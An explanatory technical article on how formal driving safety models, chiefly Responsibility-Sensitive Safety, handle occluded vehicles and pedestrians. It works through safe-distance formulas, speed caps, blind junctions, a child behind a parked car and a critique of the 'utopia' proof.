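# Hidden road users in formal driving safety models

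## Why hidden road users are a problem for formal safety models

A formal driving safety model is a set of mathematical conditions that divides traffic situations into safe and dangerous ones and specifies what a vehicle must do in the dangerous ones. The conditions are expressed in terms of distances, speeds, accelerations and delays. Engineers use them to check the decisions of an automated vehicle (the "ego vehicle") and, under stated assumptions about other road users, to prove that certain collisions cannot happen. These checks and proofs depend on knowing where other road users are, but the ego vehicle's sensors often can't detect them. A child may be standing behind a parked van, a car may be approaching from behind the corner of a building, or a vehicle on a motorway may be too far back for the sensors to pick up.

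Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, set out the best-known formal driving safety model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Human driving causes roughly one death per million hours, and they thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that by test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and changing even one line of the planning software would mean starting again. They therefore proposed rules whose consequences one can prove in advance.

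RSS is still in wide use. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical test scenarios, takes its notion of physical safety from RSS. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) says the company bases its driving policy on RSS. A planning system can also use RSS distances as a safety filter, which *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes as a monitor that checks the planned motion and applies a fallback if the check fails.

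### Safe distance and proper response

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The gap is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when three things go badly together: the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, the rear car speeds up for a moment before reacting, and then it brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is the distance $D_r$ that the rear car covers before it stands still, less the distance $D_f$ that the front car needs to stop, or zero if the difference is negative:

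$$d_{\min} = \max(0,\; D_r - D_f)$$

The two distances are

$$D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{\max,\text{brake}}}, \qquad D_r = \rho\,\frac{v_r + v_\rho}{2} + \frac{v_\rho^2}{2 a_{\min,\text{brake}}}$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and the front car;
- $\rho$ is the response time, the delay between a danger arising and the start of braking;
- $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ is the strongest acceleration of the rear car during that delay;
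- $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is the least braking the rear car must apply afterwards;
- $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ is the hardest braking the model expects of the front car;
- $v_\rho = v_r + \rho\, a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ is the speed at which the rear car starts to brake.

The first term of $D_r$ is the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, which is the response time multiplied by its average speed during that time. The second is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. Subtracting $D_f$ shortens the safe gap considerably. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the rear car has a response time of 1 s, does not accelerate during that time, and then brakes at 6.5 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a value chosen only for illustration, the safe gap is 16.7 m. If the vehicle in front is stationary, $D_f$ is zero and the gap grows to 28.7 m.

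A situation becomes dangerous at the danger threshold time, $t_b$, which older texts call the blame time. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS also defines a lateral safe distance, and the danger starts once both safe distances are violated. The distance that was violated last determines the required reaction, so a car that has come too close from behind must brake, while one that has drifted too close from the side must stop drifting. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) keeps this rule in its extension of RSS.

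In RSS, this required reaction is the proper response. Between $t_b$ and $t_b + \rho$, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. After that, it must brake by at least $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. The proof that this prevents a collision uses induction over time. The rear car starts from a safe gap, and whenever the gap stops being safe, the proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car before contact.

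Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional. If the front car brakes harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, the proof no longer holds and there may be a crash. Setting that parameter to infinity would mean treating every moving car ahead as stationary, and normal traffic would stop flowing. The researchers wanted regulators to choose the parameter values.

### The missing condition: seeing the danger

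Another condition is easier to overlook, because the formula has no symbol for it. The response time starts running at $t_b$, so the ego vehicle has to be able to notice at $t_b$ that something is wrong. With a hidden road user it can't. What counts then is the exposure time, the first moment at which nothing blocks the line of sight between the two. If exposure comes half a second after the danger threshold, a car at 50 km/h has used up 6.9 m that the safe distance never provided for. Nobody need have broken a rule: the car may have responded perfectly to everything it observed. (RSS has further definitions for occlusion, built on exactly this lag.)

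Better detection does not solve the problem. Even when Nyberg and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle correctly detects and tracks every object in its line of sight, planning is still hard.

For a stationary obstacle, with no acceleration before braking, the RSS formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance, $v\rho + v^2/2a$. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses a response time $\rho$ of 1 s and a braking deceleration $a$ of 6.5 m/s². The braking value is at the lower end of what ordinary passenger cars achieve. The response time has to cover the delay before the brakes act as well as the time a perception system takes to recognise a new road user, which may be 0.4 s or less.

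| Speed | Distance during 1 s response | Braking distance at 6.5 m/s² | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 5.3 m | 13.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 14.8 m | 28.7 m |

Graubohm and colleagues consider a pedestrian who walks out from between two parked vehicles at 1.6 m/s as the ego vehicle passes the vehicles at a lateral distance of 1 m. The pedestrian reaches the ego vehicle's path about 0.6 s after coming into view at the edge of the parked vehicle. In that time the ego vehicle travels about 5 m at 30 km/h or 9 m at 50 km/h, and its brakes have not yet begun to act.

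Whether this ends in a collision depends on how far away the car is when the person appears. At 30 km/h, the front of a car less than about 5 m away will pass the spot before the person gets there, although the person may still walk into its side. A car more than 13.7 m away can stop. Between these distances, the car cannot stop in time, and the pedestrian is safe only by halting or by getting across first. At 50 km/h, this range is about 9 m to 28.7 m. For every gap between parked vehicles that it passes, the car spends roughly 1.0 s in this range at 30 km/h and 1.4 s at 50 km/h.

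Crash records suggest that the situation is common. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, examines crashes in which a car and a pedestrian crossed paths in straight lines, the conflict behind most pedestrian deaths in its data. Something obstructed the view in 41% of 1,017 such crashes in Germany and in at least 37% of 275 in a Swedish insurer's files, where the information was missing for many of the rest. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) cites a figure of up to about 33% of fatal pedestrian accidents in Germany over two decades. These crashes mostly involved human drivers, so they show how often the geometry occurs but are weak evidence of how an automated vehicle would perform. The assumed pedestrian speed of 1.6 m/s seems mild, since pedestrians in the German reconstructions moved at about 7 km/h (1.9 m/s)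 on average just before impact, with a wide spread.

### Four standard situations

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues name four situations in which the ego vehicle may be in danger without knowing it:

- **A blind junction.** A building or fence hides traffic approaching on another road.
- **A lane change with limited rear view.** On a highway, a fast car may be coming up from behind in the target lane, outside the range at which the ego vehicle can detect it.
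- **A child behind a parked car.** The child may run into the road.
- **A stopped vehicle hidden by the car ahead.** The car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals it.

A stopped vehicle hidden by the car in front is the clearest example of how the basic formula can mislead. At 50 km/h, the follower in the earlier example was safe at 16.7 m because the car in front would also need distance to stop. If that car swerves away instead, the follower faces a stationary obstacle and needs 28.7 m. Even with the length of the departed car added, the gap is well short of that. For highway speed, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 m for braking alone, more than the gap many drivers keep. A response time of 1 s would add another 30 m.

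Driverless cars have already had collisions of this general kind. Nyberg and colleagues list three from reports filed in 2023 and 2024, in which Waymo vehicles collided with a passenger car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck, and a left-turning vehicle behind an SUV. The injuries were minor, and the reports assigned no blame.

In the lane change, unlike the other three cases, a road user can be hidden with nothing blocking the view, because the sensors may not reach far enough. Strictly, an occlusion is an area the ego vehicle cannot observe because something blocks the view, but Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, use the word for both situations. This is reasonable for their purposes, because their method identifies places where the border of the observed area crosses a lane from which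 traffic could reach the ego vehicle's path. An undetected car can come across that border whether an obstruction or limited sensor range caused it.

The two kinds of border are usually at very different distances from the car. Orzechowski and colleagues simulate a sensor that reaches 50 m in all directions. With the braking values above, a car could stop for a stationary object at that range from about 71 km/h. If the unseen object were a car coming head-on at the same speed and braking equally well, each car would have 25 m to stop in, and the limit would fall to about 46 km/h. Legal rules that tie speed to sight distance are based on the same arithmetic. The edge of a parked van, however, may be only 1 m from the ego vehicle's side. Sensor range mostly limits speed on fast roads, and parked vehicles and buildings limit it in town.

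### Assuming the worst, or leaving something out

A safety model becomes too cautious if it assumes that every unobserved spot holds a road user who behaves in the most dangerous way the model permits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected this worst-case assumption as "over defensive, non natural driving". At a blind junction, a hidden car could always be going fast enough to make pulling out unsafe, wherever the ego vehicle stands. If the model sets no upper bound on that speed, the ego vehicle never joins the main road. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* gives figures for the child behind the parked car. In its example, the camera first sees the child when they are less than 0.3 m apart along the road, but a car moving at 1 m/s needs more than 0.4 m to brake. The car would have to pass every parked vehicle at less than 1 m/s, a slow walk, even with 5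 m of space to the side.

Milder assumptions do not always restore normal speeds. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a left turn across oncoming traffic that a queue of waiting vehicles hides from the ego vehicle. An oncoming driver first sees the turning car 12 m before the point of conflict. With a quick reaction of 0.7 s and braking of 4 m/s², that driver can stop in time only from 17 mph (27 km/h) or less. Excluding reckless speeders does not help, because an ordinary driver at 25 or 30 mph is already too fast. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the worst-case approach, as they read it in RSS, is impractical in such places, and compare perfect safety at the expense of traffic flow to a car that never leaves the garage. This criticism is a little harsh, since RSS was designed to exclude the most extreme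 behaviour. However, the left turn shows that the assumptions must also exclude some everyday driving to remove the speed penalty, which is the speed or travel time lost to caution.

Every behaviour that a safety model excludes leaves some risk. If the model lets the ego vehicle assume that no child will run out at 10 km/h, a child who does so may be hit by a car that followed all its rules. Engineers use the term residual risk for the risk that remains when the vehicle respects every assumption of its safety model. Graubohm and colleagues point out that this risk is present even in their own cautious calculation. On a winter road the achievable braking can fall below 1 m/s², which increases the stopping distance from 30 km/h to more than 43 m, and a person can run several times faster than the pedestrian in their calculation walks. Quantifying the remaining risk would require knowing how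 often people step out from behind parked vehicles in the area where the car operates. Graubohm and colleagues think developers should not decide alone which of these encounters a car may fail to avoid.

A safety model needs a line between reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which the ego vehicle must allow for, and behaviour it may ignore. Engineers have drawn that line in quite different places. RSS excludes certain conduct by definition and then determines who was responsible. Orzechowski and colleagues would let the ego vehicle follow its intended path only while it can prove the path safe, and accept slower driving in the early years as a result. Other methods narrow down what could be hiding in an unobserved area, or replace the guarantee with a limit on the probability of a collision.

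## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and hidden vehicles

RSS treats hidden vehicles much as it treats hard braking, by limiting what a car must anticipate. In the basic safe-distance formula, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the rear car assume that the front car will never brake harder than a fixed limit. For areas the ego vehicle cannot see, section 3.9 of their paper classifies further situations as "unreasonable". Under Definitions 23 to 26, every vehicle may assume that these situations will not happen and must not cause them.

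Definition 23 defines the exposure time, the moment from which the ordinary proper response applies. The definition is purely geometric. It depends only on whether anything blocks the line of sight, and measuring exposure requires more detail. *OnCue* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios with occlusions, adopts the RSS definition but requires the target to be visible in three consecutive frames, and dates exposure to the first of them. The target counts as visible in a frame if a ray from the car's sensor reaches some part of it within 80 m.

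The 80 m limit matters because Definition 23 sets no maximum distance. Read literally, the definition implies that the exposure time of a car far behind on an empty motorway has already passed, even if no sensor can detect the car, because nothing blocks the view of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list sensor range among the causes of the problem, so they presumably meant the definition to account for it. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) avoids this problem by counting everything outside the sensors' field of view as occluded.

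### The blind junction and the speed cap

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to pull out of a side street, and a building hides the main road. A car on the main road has priority, but RSS still lets the ego vehicle pull out if the other car can brake in time. Without this, nobody could merge in dense traffic. After pulling out, the ego vehicle is the front car and the other car is the follower, so the basic safe-distance formula applies. The ego vehicle's own speed reduces the required gap only by its stopping distance, which is just 1.6 m at 5 m/s with braking of 8 m/s². The view it needs along the main road is therefore roughly the hidden car's stopping distance, the term $D_r$ in the safe-distance formula. With a response time of 1 s, no acceleration and braking of 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs about 30 m and a car at 70 km/h about 51 m.

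RSS allows the car to accelerate before it reacts, which increases these figures. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model for logicians and software scientists, quotes example values of 0.3 s for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration and 4 m/s² for comfortable braking. The table shows the results of adding the 2 m/s² acceleration to the simple case, and then of using all of Hasuo's values instead.

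| Speed of hidden car | 1 s, no acceleration, braking 6 m/s² | 1 s, acceleration 2 m/s², braking 6 m/s² | Hasuo's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 36 m | 30 m |
| 70 km/h | 51 m | 59 m | 56 m |
| 130 km/h | 145 m | 158 m | 179 m |

A car that accelerates for a full second from 50 km/h starts braking from 57 km/h, which adds 6 m to its stopping distance. Hasuo's car reacts quickly but brakes gently, so its stopping distance is about the same as in the simple case in town and much longer at motorway speed.

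The distances in all three columns grow without limit as speed increases, so no view is long enough for every speed. Under the simplest assumptions, a car just out of view could not stop within 40 m of clear road if it were travelling faster than about 60 km/h.

Definition 24 solves this by capping speed. It applies when two vehicles cannot see each other until the exposure time $t$, and the situation has already been dangerous since the danger threshold time $t_b$. The situation is unreasonable if either vehicle's average speed between $t_b$ and $t$, along its lane or across it, lies outside a permitted range. For example, suppose exposure comes 1.5 s after the danger threshold and the hidden car has covered 27 m in that time. Its average speed was 18 m/s, or about 65 km/h. If the upper limit is 60 km/h, the ego vehicle was entitled to assume that the hidden car would not drive this fast.

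The limits depend on the place, the layout of the scene and who has priority. They are higher on the priority road than on side streets, so a driver with priority can expect cars in side streets to approach slowly and need not brake at every corner. Under a blunter rule in an early version of the RSS paper, a car was solely to blame if it exceeded the limit at or after exposure and the other car did not. That limit was to be based on the legal speed limit and road conditions, plus a reasonable margin.

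With a cap of 50 km/h, the ego vehicle needs to see 30 m along the main road, or 36 m if the other car may still accelerate after exposure. The geometry determines whether it can see that far before its front bumper enters the path of traffic. In one example, the corner of the building is 3 m to the side of the ego vehicle's sensor, the sensor sits 2 m behind the bumper, and cars on the main road pass 4 m from the building line. The sensor has to come within about 0.4 m of the building line to see 30 m, which leaves the bumper about 2.4 m short of passing traffic. If cars pass only 1.5 m from the building line, the bumper is already about 0.3 m into their path when the sensor can see 30 m.

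Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, in *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, encountered this problem when they extended RSS to junctions without traffic lights. Their version requires a car without priority to always be able either to stop before the area where the paths conflict or to get through it safely. When paths cross, getting through safely means that a car with priority would have to brake only gently, or that the ego vehicle is out of the way at least 0.5 s before the other car could arrive. In recorded traffic, 81.4% of 4,057 crossing vehicles left more than 0.5 s. Limiting the other car to gentle braking is more considerate, but the ego vehicle must see farther. At 3 m/s², a value chosen for illustration, a hidden car at 50 km/h needs 46 m to stop.

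At a badly obstructed junction, the ego vehicle may reach the last point at which it can stop and still not see enough to go. Wang and colleagues call this a deadlock. They resolve it with an action called "squeeze", in which the car creeps forward at about 1 m/s, into the conflict area if necessary. They regard this as safe in the RSS sense. A sensible human would probably do the same, but the action meets neither of their two conditions, and it seems to rely on the other driver noticing the car and having room to react.

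Changing lanes on a motorway also requires a cap when a fast car may be approaching from beyond the range of the rear sensors. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h and could brake at 8 m/s², while the car behind has the 1 s response and 6 m/s² braking used above. The safe gap is 97 m if that car is doing 130 km/h and 210 m if it is doing 180 km/h. A rear sensor with a range of 100 m is enough only if the ego vehicle may disregard the faster car.

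### The parked bus

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate their lane-change case with a different scene. The ego vehicle is about to pass a parked bus, and a car hidden by the bus is moving sideways into the ego vehicle's lane. Under the basic rules, the hidden car may have done nothing wrong. When it started to move across, the ego vehicle was still far enough behind for the cut-in to be longitudinally safe. The gap became too short only as the ego vehicle approached, and the ego vehicle, as the car behind, then has to brake.

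Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this outcome as contrary to common sense, because the hidden driver did not make sure of being seen. Definition 24 therefore also limits sideways speed. The ego vehicle may assume that no hidden car exceeds this limit, so it doesn't have to slow down much for the bus. The same holds if the bus is moving slowly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a pedestrian behind a parked car the same way, though pedestrians also have their own rules.

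The sideways limit has no stated value. Suppose the hidden car comes into view 1 m from the ego vehicle's path. At 0.5 m/s it takes 2 s to reach that path, and in that time an ego vehicle at 50 km/h covers 28 m. The ego vehicle needs 30 m to stop, so if the hidden driver does not react at all, the limit has to be slightly below 0.5 m/s for the ego vehicle to pass at full speed. That is very slow for a car pulling out, and many drivers would exceed it without thinking.

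### The stopped car and the swerving leader

An upper limit on speed does not protect against a stationary vehicle. Definition 24 also has lower limits, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not explain. A lower limit above zero would be risky because it could let the ego vehicle ignore the end of a traffic jam around a bend. Nyberg and colleagues simulate this kind of danger with a stationary vehicle just over the crest of a hill. Their planner slows down on the approach so that it can stop if something is there. RSS would require much the same, provided the lower limit is zero.

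A stationary vehicle hidden by a moving car is different, because the moving car's behaviour gives some information about what is ahead of it. In the RSS example, the ego vehicle follows a leader at the same speed and at a safe distance, and the leader swerves to reveal a stopped car. To always be safe against this, the ego vehicle would have to keep its full braking distance from every leader. At 30 m/s, that is the 45 m calculated earlier, or 1.5 s of travel, excluding reaction time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected this as impractical on a motorway, and noted that there would be no danger if the leader had kept a safe distance from the stopped car. The leader could then stop before reaching that car, and the ego vehicle could stop before reaching the leader.

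Definition 25 turns this into a rule. A situation between two road users is unreasonable if they could not have reached it by driving properly. More exactly, no physically possible sequence of earlier states, however far back it goes, leads to the situation without an improper response by at least one of them. The ego vehicle may assume that no such situation exists between its leader and a hidden vehicle.

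To calculate the benefit, suppose every car responds within 1 s without accelerating, then brakes at 6 m/s² or more, and never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle and its leader are both travelling at 30 m/s, the leader has to start braking at least 75 m before a stopped car. Until the leader brakes, the ego vehicle may conclude that no stopped car is within 75 m of the leader. RSS requires a gap of 49 m between the two vehicles, so if the leader changes lanes without braking, the ego vehicle has at least 124 m in which to stop, more than the 105 m it needs.

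Suppose the leader breaks the rule and swerves only 40 m before the stopped car. If the leader is 4.5 m long, the ego vehicle is then about 93 m from the stopped car. It would hit the car at about 43 km/h if it braked at 6 m/s², but could stop in time if it braked at 8 m/s². RSS still requires it to respond properly to the stopped car from the exposure time, and it must swerve if it can do so without causing another crash.

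Hasuo mentions an extension of RSS by de Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki that counts swerving, as well as braking, as a way to avoid a collision. This permits shorter gaps. But a leader that may swerve doesn't have to start braking 75 m before a stopped car, so the car behind can no longer infer that the road ahead of the leader is clear because the leader isn't braking.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply Definition 25 to the leader and the stopped car, where it makes sense. Read literally, though, it covers any two road users, including the ego vehicle and the hidden vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and is 10 m from a hidden stationary car. It could not have got into that situation while responding to the car under the basic rules, so the situation would count as unreasonable and the ego vehicle could disregard it. They can't have intended this, since it would excuse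 a vehicle from responding to dangers it had failed to notice.

*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) also tests whether a hidden vehicle has a possible history, but without judging anyone's driving. It keeps a hidden vehicle's state only if at least one history leading to it is consistent with earlier sensor frames, the map and the vehicle's motion limits. A reckless leader can make the RSS conclusion false but would not by itself invalidate a conclusion drawn from earlier observations.

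### Duties toward drivers who cannot see

Definition 26 combines the rules. A vehicle must respond properly to every road user it observes. It must also respond to hidden ones, assuming that any occluded position may hold an object at any speed, unless that would be an unreasonable situation under Definition 24 or 25. The vehicle also must not cause an unreasonable situation under Definition 24.

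The last requirement makes the assumptions mutual. If cars in side streets may assume that nobody on the main road exceeds 50 km/h, the ego vehicle has to keep to 50 km/h when it drives on the main road past a blind corner. If it pulls out from behind a bus, it has to do so slowly enough to be seen. Both parties need to use the same limits. If the merging car assumes a maximum of 50 km/h but the car on the main road uses a limit of 60 km/h, they can collide even though each follows its own rules.

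A speed cap therefore shifts the speed penalty between road users without removing it. In the left turn that Shetty and colleagues analysed, where a queue hides oncoming traffic, an oncoming driver could stop in time only at 27 km/h or less. If the cap is 27 km/h, the ego vehicle can turn, but everyone driving past the queue must slow to that speed. If the cap is the normal traffic speed, the oncoming cars keep moving and the ego vehicle waits. The RSS paper leaves the choice of cap open, and that choice is arguably a question for traffic law.

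Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if it did not comply with the proper response. When everyone can see everyone else, at least one of the two parties to any collision must have broken a rule. With occlusion, it is possible that neither did. In the swerving-leader example, the ego vehicle was entitled to assume that its leader was driving properly, and the stopped car did nothing. The leader did break a rule, but it drove away without touching anyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether the leader can be blamed for a collision between two other cars.

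This weakens one of the model's main attractions. Hasuo describes the RSS principles as a way to identify who is liable, since liability falls on whoever violated them. Here that would be a driver who was not part of the collision and may be impossible to find. Graubohm and colleagues object more fundamentally that RSS aims primarily to exclude responsibility, not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The swerving leader illustrates their point, because the people in the stopped car are in the same danger whether or not the ego vehicle is to blame.

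### The "utopia" proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no collisions occur if all cars can see each other and follow the basic rules. In Lemma 6, they extend this to occlusion by claiming that if all road users comply with Definition 26, they also comply with the basic rules as if each could see all the others. It would follow that no collisions can occur, a corollary they call "Utopia is possible".

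The proof uses induction on the distance between two road users:

1. Two road users 10 cm apart must be able to see each other, so the claim holds at that distance.
2. Assume that the claim holds for all distances smaller than $d$, and suppose that two road users at distance $d$ fail to follow the basic rules toward each other.
3. They must then be hidden from each other by a third road user.
4. The third road user is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so by assumption it follows the basic rules toward both.
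5. Neither of its situations with them is therefore unreasonable under Definition 25. So the two cannot disregard each other and must respond properly, which contradicts step 2.

Step 3 does not cover buildings. A wall is not a road user and has no proper response, so steps 4 and 5 cannot be applied to it. This gap is surprising because the first example in section 3.9 is a junction hidden by a building or a fence. Hills, hedges and the limit of a sensor's range cause the same problem. A parked bus is a borderline case because it can be called a road user, but the fact that it is properly standing still does not show who is behind it.

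The proof is incomplete even where the third party is a moving vehicle. It shows only that Definition 25 does not excuse the two hidden road users for disregarding each other. They might still be excused under Definition 24, which the proof does not mention.

The gap looks repairable. If a building hides two cars from each other, the last part of Definition 26 forbids either from causing an unreasonable situation, so both keep within the speed limits of Definition 24. Each must assume that any hidden position may contain a car moving at any permitted speed. These possibilities include the other car's actual position and speed, so each car has already responded to the other as if it could see it. This argument needs no induction and doesn't depend on what blocks the view. However, both cars must use the same limits, and the argument needs a version of Definition 25 that cannot excuse a car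 from its own oversights. No such correction appears to have been published.

The repair also depends heavily on the speed limits when paths cross. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) examines collisions caused by one vehicle hiding another. Of 80 such collisions generated in simulation, 78 involved a left turn across oncoming traffic. The two drivers could see each other for 0.5 to 3.0 s before impact, or 1.65 s on average. In that average time, a car that takes 1 s to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² slows by only about 14 km/h. The vehicle blocking the view may have behaved perfectly toward both drivers, so Definition 25 rules nothing out.

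The corollary has two further limits. The underlying proof for visible traffic covers roads whose lanes all share the same geometry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the same induction works for junctions, but they do not write it out. The result also concerns only safety. A car that never leaves the side street complies fully, so some cars could be stuck there indefinitely even if there were no collisions.

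### What later proofs cover

Logicians have since made parts of RSS much more rigorous, but mostly for cars that can see each other. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) formalised the main rules for a straight road, as a challenge for verification software. Four years later, Hasuo still called the logical foundations of RSS largely unexplored. Existing proofs were on paper, which left room for human error. He lists five principles of responsibility, which he describes as informal. One is caution in areas with limited visibility, but it does not apply in the car-following example that he proves in detail.

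In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to verify the safe distances for two cars driving in the same direction or toward each other. They also proved that any shorter distance would allow a collision. They left sideways movement to future work, so their proof would not cover the parked-bus example even if the bus were not blocking the view.

Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, developed software that derives the condition under which a car at a junction can safely turn across the path of an oncoming one. They cite a report that a simulated car behaved dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS software library was supervising it, because the library was in effect using the rule for a single lane. Hasuo says that such a condition has to be checkable from the vehicles'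 current positions and speeds. A hidden vehicle's position and speed are unknown, so some rule like Definition 24 has to supply bounds on them.

Haydon and colleagues also split the "utopia" claim into a conditional statement, that there are no collisions if all vehicles comply, and the assumption that all vehicles do comply. Only the conditional statement needs a mathematical proof. They consider the assumption realistic, since authorities can impose the rules as standards and a supervising system can enforce them in automated vehicles. Hasuo is more doubtful about mixed traffic, because human drivers may not follow the rules. His doubt seems especially apt for hidden vehicles, since drivers already know to keep a safe distance from a car they can see but often fail to slow down for someone who may be waiting behind a wall.

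More recent formal work has moved further from these questions. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) expressly sets aside the responsibility principles and concentrates on engineering verified models. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* notes that the RSS rules apply to all vehicles, but considers them only for the ego vehicle because the others cannot be controlled. For limited visibility, *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), a paper on a motion planner based on an extended RSS, cites implementations by Gassmann and by Lin that weigh safety against practicality.

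## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the child behind a parked car

Pedestrians are harder to fit into RSS than cars because they have no lane and can change direction within a step, and a small child may not know the rules. Mobileye's 2018 paper on pre-crash scenarios explains how RSS should treat them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, had compiled 37 scenarios that together account for about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. The paper applies RSS to those that involve more than one road user, and leaves out cases such as vehicle failure or loss of control. Mobileye wanted to ensure that nobody applying RSS would ever clear an automated vehicle that people would blame, a strict standard for which the child behind a parked car is a hard test.

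### Pedestrians in plain view

In RSS a pedestrian has a route, as a car does. The route is obvious at a marked crossing but often isn't on a residential street, so there the ego vehicle has to consider every path the pedestrian might take, within a limit on how sharply a person can turn. It may assume that in an emergency the pedestrian continues in a straight line after their response time.

Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, so cars must yield to them. Cars have priority on roads where people on the sidewalk do not normally run out. At a crossing with signals, priority changes with the lights. Priority does not entitle a driver to hit anyone, so if a pedestrian walks out against a red light and the car can still stop, it must brake. If it is already too close to stop even with correct braking, the car is not responsible for the collision.

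Pedestrians also have a safe distance, which works like the term $D_r$ in the car-following formula. It is the distance a person covers while speeding up during the response time and then slowing to a halt. Mobileye assumes a response time of 0.5 s and a rate of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and braking. (For comparison, it estimates the sprinter Usain Bolt's acceleration at 3.09 m/s².) With these values, the distances are:

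| Pedestrian | Distance during response | Braking distance | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
| Walking at 1.6 m/s | 1.05 m | 1.69 m | 2.7 m |
| Running at 10 km/h (2.78 m/s) | 1.64 m | 3.57 m | 5.2 m |

Mobileye also gives 50 cm for the standing pedestrian, but it gives "roughly 15m" for the runner. It says that it used the same parameters, yet these give 5.0 m when the runner's speed is rounded down to 2.7 m/s, as Mobileye does. To get 15 m, the runner would need a response time of about 1.5 s, or would have to brake at only about 0.5 m/s².

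The most likely explanation is an arithmetic error. The runner starts at 2.7 m/s, covers 1.6 m before reacting, and is moving at 3.7 m/s when braking begins. The braking distance is the square of that speed, 13.7, divided by 4, which is twice the braking rate. Without the division, the total distance is 15.3 m. The December 2017 version of the RSS paper also gives 15 m, so the figure in the 2018 paper probably came from there.

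The difference matters even when the pedestrian is visible. A car may cross a runner's route only if it enters the route at more than the safe distance from the runner. If the runner then fails to stop and hits the car, the runner is responsible. With a safe distance of 15 m, the car has to leave a running child more than five seconds, but with 5.2 m it can leave less than two. The shorter distance also relies on the child noticing the car and starting to slow down within half a second, which is a lot to expect of a child chasing a ball.

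### The child who appears at 0.3 m

The hidden child in Mobileye's example also runs at 10 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues describe the assumed speed as close to the human physical limit, which seems wrong because they note that young children can run at 10 km/h.

The 1 m/s limit that Mobileye derives from this example depends on the child's safe distance of 15 m. That is more than the width of a residential street, so the child cannot be relied on to stop before reaching the car's path. The car must therefore be able to stop within the 0.3 m that remain between it and the child's route when the camera first sees the child.

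If anything, the limit is generous, because a car with a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² can stop within 0.3 m only if it is travelling at about 0.55 m/s (2 km/h) or less.

With the corrected safe distance, the claim that the child cannot stop in time still holds at ordinary passing distances. If the car passes 1 m from the parked vehicles, a child who needs 5.2 m to stop will reach the car's path. But Mobileye says that the limit of 1 m/s applies even when the car is 5 m from the parked vehicles. At that distance, the child's stopping distance exceeds the available space by only 0.2 m, or by about 2 cm with Mobileye's rounded speed. If the child does not speed up before braking, 3.3 m is enough to stop, and the claim is false at 5 m.

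The camera's line of sight further weakens the 5 m case. Suppose the camera is 2 m behind the front bumper and 1 m in from the side of the car, and the child is 0.5 m wide. At a lateral distance of 5 m, the camera can miss the child until the last 0.3 m only if the child is at least 1.3 m back from the edge of the parked cars. The child would then be at least 6.3 m from the car's path and could stop in time. With this camera position, Mobileye's conclusion holds for lateral distances up to about 4 m.

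A further objection to the 5 m case is that Mobileye does not apply the arrival-time test in this example. Under that test, RSS treats two crossing routes as safe if the two parties cannot arrive at the crossing point at the same time. A child running steadily needs 1.8 s to cover 5 m, while a 4.5 m car that is 0.3 m short of the child's line and travelling at 30 km/h passes it completely in about 0.6 s. On a wide street the test would remove most of the need to crawl, but not when the car passes at 1 m, because a running child can then reach the car's side before it has gone by.

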